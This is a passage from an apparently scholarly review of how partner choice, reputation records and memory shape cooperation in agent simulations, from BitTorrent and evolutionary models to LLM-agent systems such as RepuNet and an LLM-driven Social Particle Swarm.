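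Hruschka and Henrich let these settings evolve. After each round, one agent died and another reproduced, with the odds favoring agents that had earned more, and the offspring differed slightly from their parents. Some agents always defected. In a population of 400, with that same benefit and 5% of moves going wrong, about 81% of agents came to use the cooperative strategy, compared with the 50% expected from random mutation alone. Even these agents defected against most strangers when their lists were full, because their average cliquishness was 0.85.

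Cliquish agents also consistently displaced a population of defectors when they started as 8 agents out of 400. Agents that left after a single defection and cooperated with every stranger died out when 5% of moves went wrong. That fits the earlier point about losing good partners over accidents, but the two strategies also treated strangers differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in outcomes came from forgiveness.

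Here the continuation probability resulted from the agents' choice of partners, which produced the lasting relationships that direct reciprocity requires. In one run, about 11% of the relationships that reached a second round ended after it. By the tenth meeting, the chance that a pair would meet again had settled at about 0.96.

The low threshold succeeded partly because most defectors in the model were easy to recognize. Hruschka and Henrich also tested agents that defected only part of the time, and cliquish agents still made up 86–97% of the population whenever cooperation produced a net benefit. But they expect a higher threshold to do better against defectors that can change how often they defect. With the example's settings, the partner described earlier that helps twice and then refuses once would never score below 0.25, so it would keep its place indefinitely.

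### BitTorrent

BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, brought per-partner accounts into everyday use. People downloading the same file send pieces of it to one another. As Cohen (2003) explains in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent*, each user's program measures how fast its partners have sent it data over roughly the last 20 seconds and by default sends data to four of them, favoring the fastest. It updates this selection every ten seconds. One partner receives data regardless of speed, and the program picks a new one every 30 seconds, which helps newcomers get started and may find a better partner. A central server helps users find one another but doesn't control who sends data to whom.

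Earlier versions of BitTorrent used long-term totals, much like Sen's balance. Cohen reports that these totals performed poorly because the value of bandwidth changes too quickly. How far back a record should go therefore depends on how fast conditions change, as well as on how often partners make mistakes.

BitTorrent depended in part on people running software that gave more data than it had to, so its success doesn't prove that reciprocity sustained it. In *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, Piatek, Isdal and colleagues found that all users were contributing data that did not improve their own downloads. They wrote a program that sent data only where it brought the most in return, and it improved download performance by a median of 70% for a user with a 1-megabit upload connection. If everyone used such a program, average performance could fall.

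### Agents that have to learn to reciprocate

Sen programmed the agents to reciprocate. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), agents instead learned their strategies from scratch by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Agents that could choose their partners learned tit-for-tat, while agents paired at random learned to always defect. But the agents that chose partners could see everyone's latest move, including moves made against others.

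Leung, Turrini and colleagues removed this information in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (2026). Their agents remembered only each partner's last move against them. The agents learned whom to choose and whether to cooperate, but could not refuse to play with an agent that had chosen them. Mutual cooperation stayed below 20% of games. It rose above 40% when both the choosing agent and the chosen agent used the game to update their preferences among partners.

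The researchers then had one randomly selected agent watch each game and remember both players' moves. In this Observer Model, over 90% of games in a population of 30 ended in mutual cooperation. With 50 agents, the rate fell to about 85%, but adding a second observer raised it above 90% again. Leung and colleagues conclude that direct experience alone is insufficient, "particularly in large societies", but in their main experiments they varied the population size only with observers present.

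Without observers, agents chose an average of only 1.5 different partners per training episode, compared with 4.26 in the Observer Model. They knew little about other agents, and what they knew misled them when a partner changed its strategy. Most ended up always defecting. With observers, agents using tit-for-tat attracted more partners and became the largest group, which made defection less profitable and led defectors to change strategy.

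This result raises a concern about Diau's planned first simulation, in which agents score partners only on their own dealings with them. Yet Hruschka and Henrich's cliquish agents also relied only on direct experience, and they did well. They averaged a partner's behavior over several rounds, mostly defected against strangers once their lists were full, and met regularly only with partners that had also chosen them. The learning agents judged a partner by a single move and could not refuse to play with an exploiter. Any of these differences might explain the conflicting results, but neither study varied them one at a time.

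### From fixed rules to records in words

A fixed rule always turns the same record into the same choice or the same odds, so Sen could raise β and know that the change had caused the selfish agents' gains. Any agent that helps strangers loses something to each defector it meets and has to recover that loss from good partners. This conclusion also applies to LLM agents because it doesn't depend on how an agent interprets its record.

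Simulations with fixed rules cannot predict how much weight an LLM will give to what it reads. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the prompt lists the results of past rounds, gives a 99% chance of another round and instructs the model to reason briefly before it chooses, but it contains no threshold or forgetting factor. The model might treat an old defection as an accident, as grounds for retaliation or as a sign of what the partner will do next. The prompt in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly describes the history as "for reference only, not a rule to follow" and instructs the model to choose based on an "overall impression".

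Researchers can estimate an LLM agent's rule from its behavior. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), for example, an LLM agent plays ten-round games against tit-for-tat, random play, constant cooperation and constant defection. But such an estimate applies to a model with a particular prompt. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) notes that instructions heavily influence how an LLM plays.

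A hundred more favors change one number in Sen's formula but not the calculation. An LLM agent given its full history has a hundred more entries to read, which can change how it reasons about the partner as well as the information it has.

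## RepuNet, in which agents rate partners and cut ties

Of the systems researchers have simulated, RepuNet comes closest to Diau's full design. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) built it to keep cooperation from breaking down in groups of LLM agents, and they describe it in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (MASs are multi-agent systems). Each agent remembers its partners, rates them and uses the ratings to decide how to act and which ties to keep, so RepuNet has all three of Diau's components. The agents also gossip and rate themselves, which goes beyond Diau's plan for a first simulation.

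The language model writes each rating, revises it later and decides how to act on it without a formula. Sen's couriers and Hruschka and Henrich's cliquish agents followed programmed rules for all of this.

### One encounter, step by step

Suppose two agents, A and B, meet for the first time in a prisoner's dilemma. A cooperates and B defects, so A gets 0 points and B gets 5.

A then writes a short description of B's reputation and rates B from −1 to 1. In the paper's example, a resident named James is described as "too self-centered". The rating is RepuNet's version of a reciprocity score. *A Reputation System for Large Language Model-based Multi-agent Systems* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, reproduces the prompts in an appendix. The prompts list traits for the agent to consider, including trustworthiness, competence and "pro-sociality", defined as an "inclination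 to help and cooperate with others".

The agent divides a total of 1 among five levels, from very bad to very good, and the rating is calculated from that split. If the levels count as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, an agent that puts 0.3 on very bad, 0.6 on bad and 0.1 on neutral gives a rating of −0.6. The single number loses some of this detail. A partner rated entirely neutral gets 0, and so does one rated half very good and half very bad, although the second is much harder to predict.

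B rates A in the same way. If they meet again, each updates its rating using the new encounter, its memory of earlier ones and the old rating. Unlike a moving average, the model can give the latest act a different weight each time. A might excuse B's second defection or treat it as decisive, and nothing in the system keeps its judgments consistent.

Each agent also rates itself. Ren and colleagues define this self-reputation as an agent's idea of how others see it, and they included it to encourage agents to protect their reputations. But the agent has to infer it from its own character description, its memory of the encounter and its previous self-rating. B isn't told what A wrote, so B could exploit A and still rate itself highly.

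A then decides whether to gossip about B, depending on how satisfied it is with B's behavior. If it does, it chooses a listener, C, from its network. C summarizes the gossip and rates its credibility on a five-point scale, considering A's reputation and how much past gossip was unconvincing. C then updates its rating of B, or creates one if the two have never met. C uses its own judgment to decide how much to discount the gossip, whereas Jøsang and Ismail's system calculates the discount.

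Finally, A decides whether to form a tie with B or, if it already has one, whether to cut it. The prompt contains A's character description, its memory of B, and B's reputation. A answers yes or no and gives a reason. Since there is no cut-off score, two agents that rate B at −0.2 may decide differently. Ties run in one direction, so A can drop B while B still counts A as a potential partner. C can also drop B because of gossip, but it cannot form a tie with an agent it has never met.

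### Twenty agents in three scenarios

Ren and colleagues ran the system with 20 agents, all using GPT-4o mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model. The agents started without ties and met in pairs, at random or by choosing partners based on reputation. Some had prosocial character descriptions and others selfish ones. The appendix to the longer version prints ten of each for two of the three scenarios. Liam O'Connor, for example, is a 53-year-old Irishman who puts his own comfort first and avoids sacrifices that bring him no clear advantage. Akiko Sato, 38, from Japan, will put up with heat and power cuts for the good of her community.

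The first scenario was a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier. In the second, which the researchers adapted from a field experiment with people, agents decided whether to join a voluntary program to reduce energy use. Joining inconveniences the agent but benefits everyone. The agents talked in pairs and could change their decisions after every five rounds of conversation.

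The third scenario was an investment game. Each agent starts with 10 units and plays either an investor or a trustee. The trustee proposes how to divide the proceeds, and if the investor accepts, the trustee receives double the invested money. If the investor puts in 4 units and the trustee promises to return 5 of the resulting 8, the trustee earns 3 units by keeping its promise. It can earn 8 by breaking it, which leaves the investor 4 units poorer. Here only the trustee can cheat after the other side has committed, and its main reason not to is that it may want investors later.

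Control agents faced the same scenarios with character descriptions, a memory and the ability to act. They could still form a network, but they could not rate anyone or pass on reputations.

### Taking out ratings and gossip

The researchers also removed ratings and gossip separately. Such an experiment, which takes out one part of a system to see what that part contributed, is an ablation. The table gives cooperation rates over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs:

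| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and gossip | 0.93 ± 0.04 | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 0.98 ± 0.02 |
| Ratings without gossip | 0.90 ± 0.04 | 0.81 ± 0.04 | 0.96 ± 0.01 |
| Gossip without ratings | 0.46 ± 0.21 | 0.29 ± 0.07 | 0.26 ± 0.34 |
| Neither | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.19 ± 0.06 | 0.17 ± 0.08 |

Ren and colleagues write that cooperation fell "below 20%" both without ratings and without the whole system. Their figures support this only for agents that had neither ratings nor gossip. With gossip alone, cooperation was between 26% and 46%.

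The second row is the most relevant to Diau's proposal because agents without gossip could rate partners only on their own dealings with them, as in Diau's planned first simulation. These agents still cooperated in 81% to 96% of decisions. With gossip, the rate was only two to four percentage points higher. It rose in all three scenarios, but the increase was about as large as the variation the table reports, so it could be due to chance.

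Ratings made a far larger difference. Among agents that did not gossip, adding ratings raised cooperation from 9% to 90% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 19% to 81% in the energy scenario and from 17% to 96% in the investment game.

Gossip did help agents without ratings in the prisoner's dilemma, raising cooperation from 9% to 46%, but the gain was only about ten points in the other two scenarios. In the investment game, the variation of 0.34 was larger than the average, so the average is a poor guide to any single run. Perhaps gossip and ratings provide much the same warning about bad partners, so agents that already have one gain little from the other.

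The small size of the group probably also limited the effect of gossip. Each of the 20 agents has only 19 possible partners and repeatedly meets the ones it has ties with, so it soon has its own experience to rely on.

Leung and colleagues' learning agents did poorly when they relied only on direct experience. Like Hruschka and Henrich's cliquish agents, RepuNet agents judged a partner on more than its last move and could cut ties with it. Unlike Leung's agents, they also started with a language model's knowledge of how people treat cheaters.

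### Clusters, outcasts and friendly gossip

The networks changed along with the cooperation rates. In the prisoner's dilemma, control agents formed only a few loose ties, while RepuNet agents gradually formed a dense cluster of cooperators with good reputations and left defectors isolated. RepuNet agents formed a similar cluster in the energy scenario, where control agents formed ties almost indiscriminately. In the investment game, the control agents' network began with loose clusters and fell apart as trustees broke their agreements, while the RepuNet agents' cluster eventually included every agent with a high reputation.

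This is the pattern Diau predicted, and it arose without anyone assigning partners or publishing scores. But the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for cooperation, because Ren and colleagues illustrate it with snapshots from only one of the five runs in each scenario. There also cannot have been many outcasts by the end, since only three of the 20 agents stayed out of the energy program if 85% joined.

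Agents that cooperated more had better reputations in all three scenarios, and the correlation was statistically significant each time. The researchers interpret this as a loop in which cooperation earns a good reputation and a good reputation encourages further cooperation. The correlation supports the first half of that loop, because it shows that GPT-4o mini's ratings followed what agents did. This is useful evidence because LLM raters' standards shifted considerably in the negotiations that Sarker and colleagues studied. However, the correlation cannot show that a good reputation made any agent more cooperative.

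Ren and colleagues used a language model trained to detect sentiment to classify the gossip in the energy scenario, and found that about 90% was positive. One agent, for example, praised Isabella for "her perspective on the program as an empowering opportunity for our community". Agents mentioned more often in gossip also had better reputations. The researchers contrast this with human gossip, which they describe as more negative.

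The contrast may be weak evidence about LLMs in general. When 85% of agents join the program, there is little bad behavior to report. The prompt also describes sharing a different view with a friend as "effective and constructive", which does not encourage malice.

Gossip may have added so little partly because most of it was favorable. A listener can cut a tie after hearing bad news, but good news about a stranger does not let it form one. If nine reports in ten are favorable, gossip seldom changes the network, though it can still improve a listener's rating of an agent it may meet later.

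### Why the agents cooperated

The control agents also had a memory and the freedom to form ties, but their cooperation still collapsed, so those two features were not enough in these scenarios. Their memory was a general store of what an agent had perceived rather than a separate record for each partner. The comparison therefore doesn't show how agents would behave with a full history of each partner and no ratings, a setup used in some other simulations.

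The collapse may have happened because control agents let a bad experience with one partner affect how they treated others. With ten selfish agents in a group of 20, a prosocial agent that meets three others at random, one after another, has about an 89% chance of meeting at least one selfish agent. If it then becomes wary of everyone, defection spreads among agents that would have cooperated with each other. A rating ties the bad experience to the partner responsible. Ren and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits how far cooperation fell. Even if every agent that joined the energy program without RepuNet was prosocial, at least six of the ten prosocial agents stayed out on average.

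In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object that RepuNet includes altruistic agents from the start, which leaves open whether purely self-interested agents would cooperate. This matters most in the first few rounds. RepuNet agents have no rating of a stranger until they meet it or hear gossip about it, so some agent has to cooperate without evidence. The prosocial agents' character descriptions give them a reason to do so, but a group of 20 agents with Liam O'Connor's description might never start cooperating.

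The altruists cannot account for all the cooperation that followed, though. If all ten of them joined the energy program, a rate of 85% means that seven of the ten selfish agents joined too. The prisoner's dilemma result is harder to interpret because isolated agents may play fewer games. If ten agents always cooperated, ten always defected, and the defectors played a tenth as often as the cooperators, about 91% of decisions would be cooperative even though no agent had changed its behavior. The energy scenario does not have this problem if every agent's decision counts whether or not it has ties.

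In that scenario, an agent that joins the program helps everybody, so no agent can reward or punish a particular partner by joining or staying out. As Ren and colleagues describe it, ties affect whom an agent talks to, and losing one does not reduce its energy or comfort. A selfish agent that cared only about its own convenience would have stayed out whatever its reputation. Most of the agents joined anyway, so something other than the material benefits of reciprocity must have led them to join.

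The self-ratings are an obvious candidate. After each encounter, an agent rates its own trustworthiness and willingness to help, and stores the rating in its database to guide later behavior. An agent that has just described itself as reliable may act reliably to match that description, regardless of what it expects its partners to do. The researchers removed self-ratings and partner ratings together, so the ablation shows that the two jointly made a large difference. It does not isolate the effect of partner ratings, and Diau's proposal depends on those alone.

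The partner ratings could have a similar side effect. To fill them in, agents must repeatedly consider whether others are honest and helpful, which presents the game as a test of character. In experiments by Pal and colleagues, one sentence about maximizing points could turn cooperators into defectors, so repeated instructions to judge partners by their "pro-sociality" might increase cooperation just as strongly.

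Ren and colleagues argue that their results do not depend on the wording of one prompt, since cooperation rose in all three scenarios with different task descriptions. But the prompts were similar across scenarios, so this is only weak evidence that their shared instructions did not affect the results. The paper also claims that the agents determine reputations and ties by themselves. This is true in the sense that no central authority rates or punishes them, but the designers' instructions gave every agent the same idea of what makes a good partner.

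Further ablations could separate these explanations. Researchers could remove the self-ratings and keep the partner ratings, or the reverse. They could also let agents write partner ratings and then shuffle them, so that A receives its rating of C when it meets B. The agents would still think about reputation as often, but the ratings would no longer identify good partners. If cooperation survived the shuffling, most of it would be due to the prompts. A version with ratings but random pairing would show how much cooperation depends on the freedom to cut ties, which the existing ablation does not remove separately.

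Results with other models make it unlikely that the effect is peculiar to GPT-4o mini. According to the appendix of the longer version, Alibaba's Qwen3 Plus cooperated at a rate of 0.95 with RepuNet and 0.10 without it, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated at 0.95 with it and 0.25 without. These tests compared the complete system with no system, so they do not show whether the two models would have cooperated as much if only gossip had been removed.

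It is also uncertain how long the cooperation would have lasted, because Ren and colleagues ended each experiment once the cooperation rate had stabilized. All 20 agents were present from the beginning, so the clusters never faced a newcomer that behaved well until it had enough ties and then began to defect.

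## Simulations in which agents add, drop or leave partners

RepuNet agents wrote a rating of each partner before deciding whether to cut a tie. In several other simulations, agents chose partners using less information, such as one remembered move or a few informal notes. The simulations also differ in who can end a relationship, and some measure ties but not cooperation.

### Cutting ties after one remembered move

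Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, gave eight agents $1.00 each and linked them in a network for 16 rounds. An agent that cooperates pays $0.05 for each of its neighbors, and each neighbor receives $0.10. An agent that defects pays nothing. Any two neighbors therefore face a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gains $0.05, but if only one defects, it gains $0.10 and the other loses $0.05. Against a partner that responds to one defection by defecting forever, cooperating earns at least as much as defecting once the continuation probability reaches 0.5, the same threshold as with the payoffs used earlier.

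After each round, the program randomly picks one of an agent's neighbors or an agent it has no tie with. The agent decides whether to keep or remove a neighbor, or whether to add a stranger, based on what that agent did in the previous round. Its record of a partner therefore covers only one move. It also sees how a stranger has just treated others, which agents in Diau's planned first simulation could not know.

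The agents ran on four small, freely available models. In mixed groups, each model controlled two agents. The researchers started from three standard types of random network, which also differed in how many neighbors an agent had on average. The cooperation rates were:

| | Watts–Strogatz (6.25 neighbors) | Barabási–Albert (3.5) | Erdős–Rényi (2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
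| Llama3 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Gemma3 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Phi3 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| All agents | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

When all eight agents ran on the same model, Mistral agents always cooperated and Phi3 agents did so in 32% to 43% of decisions. Groups of Mistral or Llama3 agents tended to gain ties and become more tightly knit, while Gemma3 groups lost ties.

In Fardnia and colleagues' simulations, the mixed groups also gained ties and did not shut defectors out, although the paper concludes that cooperation strengthens ties and defection breaks networks apart. In the densest network, the average number of neighbors rose to 6.5 out of a possible 7, so 26 of the 28 possible ties existed. Thirteen of the possible ties involved at least one of the two Phi3 agents, and at least 11 of those must have existed, even though Phi3 agents defected about seven times in ten. The sparsest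 network ended with 20 ties, at least five of which must have involved a Phi3 agent.

The researchers attribute the higher cooperation in the Erdős–Rényi network to its random structure, which they think lets agents interact more broadly. Its lower density may also contribute, because cooperating costs more with more neighbors, and an agent that cannot afford it has to defect. An agent with six neighbors that all defect can pay for only three rounds of cooperation, while an agent with two such neighbors can pay for ten.

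The experiment cannot show how much partner choice or memory contributed, because agents in every condition could change their ties and see others' last moves. Mistral agents might have cooperated just as much in a fixed network. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) compared fixed and changing networks of people. Cooperation decayed when ties were fixed, reshuffled at random every round or open to change only occasionally. It stayed high when participants could change their ties often, and they tended to drop defectors and link to cooperators.

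Those participants made a single choice that applied to all their neighbors, as the LLM agents did. Under that rule, nobody can refuse to help a defector without also refusing everyone else, so cutting the tie is the only way to punish one neighbor alone. *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* reports an experiment with 2,675 people in which participants cooperated as much in fixed networks as in changing ones when they could choose separately for each neighbor. Diau's agents would also choose separately, so the freedom to cut ties may add less to their cooperation than the first human experiment suggests.

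The wording of the prompt affected cooperation more than the starting network did. Under a neutral prompt, the LLM agents cooperated in 65% of decisions, compared with 93% when instructed to maximize society's wealth and 89% when instructed to maximize their own. The 89% is surprising because a similar sentence made three of the five models tested by Pal and colleagues defect almost always. Fardnia's group added the phrase to the instructions about both ties and cooperation, so it may have raised cooperation partly by changing which partners agents kept. Even the neutral prompt included an instruction to decide "based on neighbors' previous choices", which amounts to a suggestion to reciprocate.

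### Leaving a partner, with or without a replacement

An agent can also leave a partner in the middle of a repeated game. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025), six agents played a prisoner's dilemma tournament in which each pair met for one match. Either player could end the match after any round and move on to its next opponent. Each agent's total allowance of rounds was too small to play every match to full length, so leaving a bad partner saved rounds for a better one.

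When choosing a move, an agent saw only the history of the current match. Every five rounds it also drafted a plan, and for this it saw the history of all its past matches. The agent could use this longer history to improve its general strategy, but not to return to a good partner, because no two agents were matched more than once.

With the prompt's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that exploited each of its five opponents once and then left would earn at most 25 points. Nine rounds of mutual cooperation earn 27, so cheating and leaving was a poor plan for anyone who could find a cooperative partner. Yet two of the three models mostly defected when each agent played for itself:

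| | Each agent for itself | Matches against the other team only | Matches against everyone, in teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Phi4 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Cogito | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Tonini and Galke tested the theory that repeated interaction and competition between groups together produce more cooperation than either does alone. They found support for it in the last column, where Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most. A simpler explanation is that agents cooperated to raise their team's score. In that condition, the prompt told them to pursue the highest team score as well as the highest personal score, and 6 of the 15 matches were between teammates. Two teammates who cooperate earn their team 6 points per round, compared with 5 if one exploits the other and 2 if both defect. Cooperating with a teammate therefore raises the team's score even if the teammate never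 cooperates in return, and most of the extra cooperation did occur within teams.

The same two models also cooperated more on the first move, when the prompt hid the opponent's identity. Qwen3's rate rose from 27% to 39% and Phi4's from 29% to 43%. But an agent that knew the rules could work out that two of its five opponents were teammates, so it had more reason than before to cooperate with an unknown player.

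Agents could leave in all three conditions, so these figures do not isolate the effect of leaving, but they show that being able to leave is not enough to make every model cooperate. Agents could reject an opponent but could not choose the next one, and all the agents used the same model and instructions. The prompt also gave the "highest personal score" as the goal, which might encourage an agent to beat its partner instead of building up points with it.

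Wang, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory*, put agents in nearly the opposite position, where they could not replace any partner. The sociologist George Homans described social life as exchange, in which people repeat what others have rewarded. Three agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet each received 15 units of a different resource per round. A single unit was worth 1 point, a pair of different units 4 and a set of all three 9. The agents negotiated trades, then simultaneously decided how much to hand over, and could break their promises.

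Each agent here had a much fuller partner record, with the complete history of negotiations and trades, and scored its affinity for each partner from 1 to 5. Agents could not remove each other from the group, but they could stop trading with a partner.

The incentives strongly favored keeping promises. An agent that keeps its 15 units earns 15 points for the round. If it swaps five units with each of the others, it has five complete sets, worth 45 points. If it takes their ten units and gives nothing, it has the same five sets plus ten spare units, worth 55 in all. Cheating therefore gains 10 points once, but the agent loses 30 in every later round if both partners stop trading with it. By the same calculation as for the prisoner's dilemma, keeping promises earns at least as much as cheating when the continuation probability is 0.25 or higher.

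Agents traded cautiously at first and then in larger amounts, and they punished broken promises in proportion to their size. Exchange with the offender fell by 33.3% after a breach worth up to 5, by 65.1% after one worth 5 to 10, and by 97% after one worth 10 to 15.

Wang and colleagues treat these responses as evidence that the agents behave as Homans expected of people. However, the prompts included instructions to "strictly reduce trade volumes with unreliable partners" and to stop dealing with those who failed repeatedly. The prompts also included a statement that betrayal had been more common near the end of past games, and the agents did break more promises in the last rounds. The results show that the model could apply such instructions in a graded way, but they are weak evidence that it would punish cheats without being told to.

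Trade recovered when the researchers extended one run from 10 to 20 rounds. Each agent was the main source of a resource that the others needed, so an agent that boycotted a cheat also hurt itself. Three human participants behaved similarly when each traded with two LLM agents that the researchers had programmed to withhold everything they promised in round 10. A shortage of partners makes the threat of leaving more serious, as the first section explained, but it also means that carrying out the threat hurts the agent that leaves.

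### Favored partners without a dilemma

Agents may form lasting ties in settings where they give up little or nothing by helping. Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025), in *Learning to Make Friends*, placed 30 GPT-4o mini agents on a simulated social network to discuss climate change for 15 rounds. Each agent took three actions per round, such as posting, commenting or sending a private message. Agents remembered their past conversations and what they had learned about one another.

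The program kept a tie strength between 0 and 1 for each direction of each pair. After a round with contact, it applied the formula

new strength = old strength + (1 − old strength) × (evidence − minimum evidence),

with a cap on the increase per round. The evidence came either from signals such as likes and tone or from an agent's rating of the other from 0 to 5, based only on the latest round. If the old strength is 0.5, the evidence 0.8 and the minimum 0.2, the tie grows by 0.3, unless the cap is lower. In a round without contact, the tie loses a fixed fraction of its strength.

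This resembles a moving average with decay, but hostile behavior cannot weaken a tie. Evidence below the minimum leaves the tie unchanged, and even a "dislike" counts as contact, so a partner that is hostile in every round keeps its tie. A friendly partner that stops making contact slowly loses its tie, although no agent formally ends the relationship.

With the agents' own ratings, the density and clustering of the final networks often came close to those of real social networks. Schneider and colleagues did not measure cooperation in a dilemma. Their prompt also told agents whose goals gave social interaction a large weight to reply to anyone who had messaged them, so some of the reciprocity came from the instructions.

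In *Experimental evidence on the emergent social network patterns of LLM-driven multi-agent system*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the language model raise or lower a relationship score by up to 3 points after an interaction, on a scale from −100 to 100. They found more two-way ties, and more new ties between agents with partners in common, than in randomly rewired networks. But their measure of a team's cohesion ignores whether relationships are positive or negative, so a team whose members are on bad terms can still score high.

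Agents' choice of partners also depends on what they can see of one another. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), agents with memory but no task formed lasting pairs that depended more on what they expressed in the moment than on their traits. The paper contrasts this with experiments in which agents pick from a menu of labeled candidates and go by the labels. The agents in Fardnia's experiment likewise had little except a candidate's last move to go by, so their choices do not show whether agents would look up a partner's record on their own.

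In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), records affected partner choice less directly. Five GPT-5.1 agents played 50 games of Avalon, in which three loyal players try to complete missions and two evil players secretly try to sabotage them. A leader proposes a team for each mission, and everyone votes on it. After each game, the program revealed the roles, and each agent wrote a short observation about every other player to carry into later games. Agents could not leave the group, but leaders and voters could keep a player off a team.

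To measure reputation, Ellawela counted favorable words such as "trustworthy" and "straightforward" in the agents' notes from the first 20 games. In the remaining games, the two best-regarded players were on approved teams 150 times, 46% more than the two worst-regarded, who were on them 103 times. Excluding the times leaders picked themselves, the difference was 38%.

This is a correlation among four players in one series of games, and luck in drawing roles could explain part of it. Agents called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was loyal and never after games in which he was evil. A player who often drew a loyal role would therefore get more praise, although the program drew new roles every game and past loyalty did not predict the next role. Some agents noticed this problem. In game 35, Bob warned that relying on past games "can be a trap if either of you rolled evil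 this time."

Ellawela also ran 60 games with memory and 60 without, in groups of five to ten. Evil players won 40 of the games with memory and 48 of those without. Memory may have helped the loyal side, but chance could produce a gap of that size. Neither result measures whether agents cooperate when it means giving something up, because the program made loyal players support every mission.

Evil players had a reason to look trustworthy at first. When agents had a medium or high reasoning allowance, evil players let early missions succeed and sabotaged later ones in 9 of 12 games. They did the same in 27 of 76 other five-player games, where the allowance was low. An agent that chose partners by their record would have kept such a player until the sabotage began.

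## Partner histories in the Social Particle Swarm

Unlike these simulations, a 2026 simulation of 100 LLM agents varied only how much agents remembered about their partners in a dilemma. It provides the strongest population-level evidence against Diau's design. Cooperation fell from about 90% among agents with no record of past dealings to about 8% among agents that could see their last three dealings with each neighbor. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with another model, longer records made agents cooperate more.

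### Moving as partner choice

The simulation builds on the Social Particle Swarm, a model that Nishimoto, Suzuki and Arita (2023) analyze in *Social Particle Swarm Model for Investigating the Complex Dynamics of Social Relationships*. The model represents individuals as particles on a plane, and the distance between two particles represents their social closeness. In the original version, each particle follows fixed rules. It cooperates if the share of cooperators among its neighbors in the previous step was above its personal threshold. It moves toward neighbors that give it a positive payoff and away from those that give it a negative payoff, and the nearest neighbors have the most influence. These rules produce a cycle in which cooperators gather into a cluster, defectors invade it, and the cluster bursts apart.

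Suzuki, Ito and colleagues (2018), in *An Online Experimental Framework for Cooperative Relationships*, had groups of 23 and 13 students play a version of the model as an online game. The screen showed players what their neighbors were currently doing, but not their earlier choices. Average cooperation ranged from about 63% to 82% across sessions, and clusters of cooperators kept forming and dissolving. In preliminary experiments, where every player could see all the others, defectors chased cooperators around the plane and came to dominate. Suzuki and colleagues think full visibility made cooperators easy to find, although a floor on scores also meant that players already at zero lost nothing from mutual defection.

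In 2026, a team that included two of the Social Particle Swarm's designers replaced its fixed rules with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each of 500 steps, agents play a prisoner's dilemma with all the agents within a certain radius and move toward or away from them. Agents therefore choose partners by moving, because two agents keep playing each other only while they stay within range.

Each agent gains 1 point from mutual cooperation and loses 1 from mutual defection. An agent that defects against a cooperator gains 2, and the cooperator loses 2. These payoffs favor cooperation more than the usual ones do. Against a partner that responds to one defection by defecting forever, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if the continuation probability is at least (2 − 1)/(2 + 1), or one third, compared with one half under the usual payoffs. The payoffs also give agents a reason to leave defectors,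 since an agent with no neighbors gets 0, which is better than losing a point to mutual defection.

The researchers varied the history length from 0 to 3. With a length of 3, an agent sees its last three interactions with each neighbor. The program keeps these records when a neighbor moves away, so the agent sees them again if the neighbor returns. The agents have partner-specific memory, the first of Diau's components. However, the records are not turned into scores, and agents do not write ratings as they do in RepuNet. Even with a history length of 0, agents can see what their neighbors are currently doing.

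### Opposite results from two models

In the main experiment, each agent had scores on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The researchers also ran Gemini agents without personalities, and agents with personalities on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that anyone can download. They ran each history length ten times, or three times for the agents without personalities. The average cooperation rates were:

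| History length | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, with personalities | 0.899 | 0.260 | 0.139 | 0.078 |
| Gemini, without personalities | 0.962 | 0.834 | 0.750 | 0.509 |
| Gemma, with personalities | 0.279 | 0.564 | 0.630 | 0.766 |

Gemini agents with personalities formed stable clusters of cooperators when they had no records. With longer records, clusters formed and collapsed in cycles, as in the original model, and with the longest records the population ended up as scattered defectors.

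Among agents with personalities, most of the drop in cooperation came from remembering one past interaction instead of none, which lowered cooperation by 64 percentage points. The same change lowered it by only 13 points among agents without personalities, and about half of their decisions were still cooperative at a history length of 3. Personalities seem to have made agents much more sensitive to partner histories, although three runs per history length give only a rough estimate.

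Gemma agents mostly defected when they had no records and cooperated more with each past interaction added to their records. At a history length of 3, a dense cluster of cooperators dominated the plane by the last step. Agents averaged 22.8 neighbors at that length and 23.9 without records, so records changed how agents treated their neighbors more than how many neighbors they had.

Records of past dealings therefore don't always destroy cooperation. Gemma agents that remembered their partners and could move away from them formed a cooperative cluster without ratings, gossip or central rules, which is close to what Diau predicted.

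### What the agents wrote about the past

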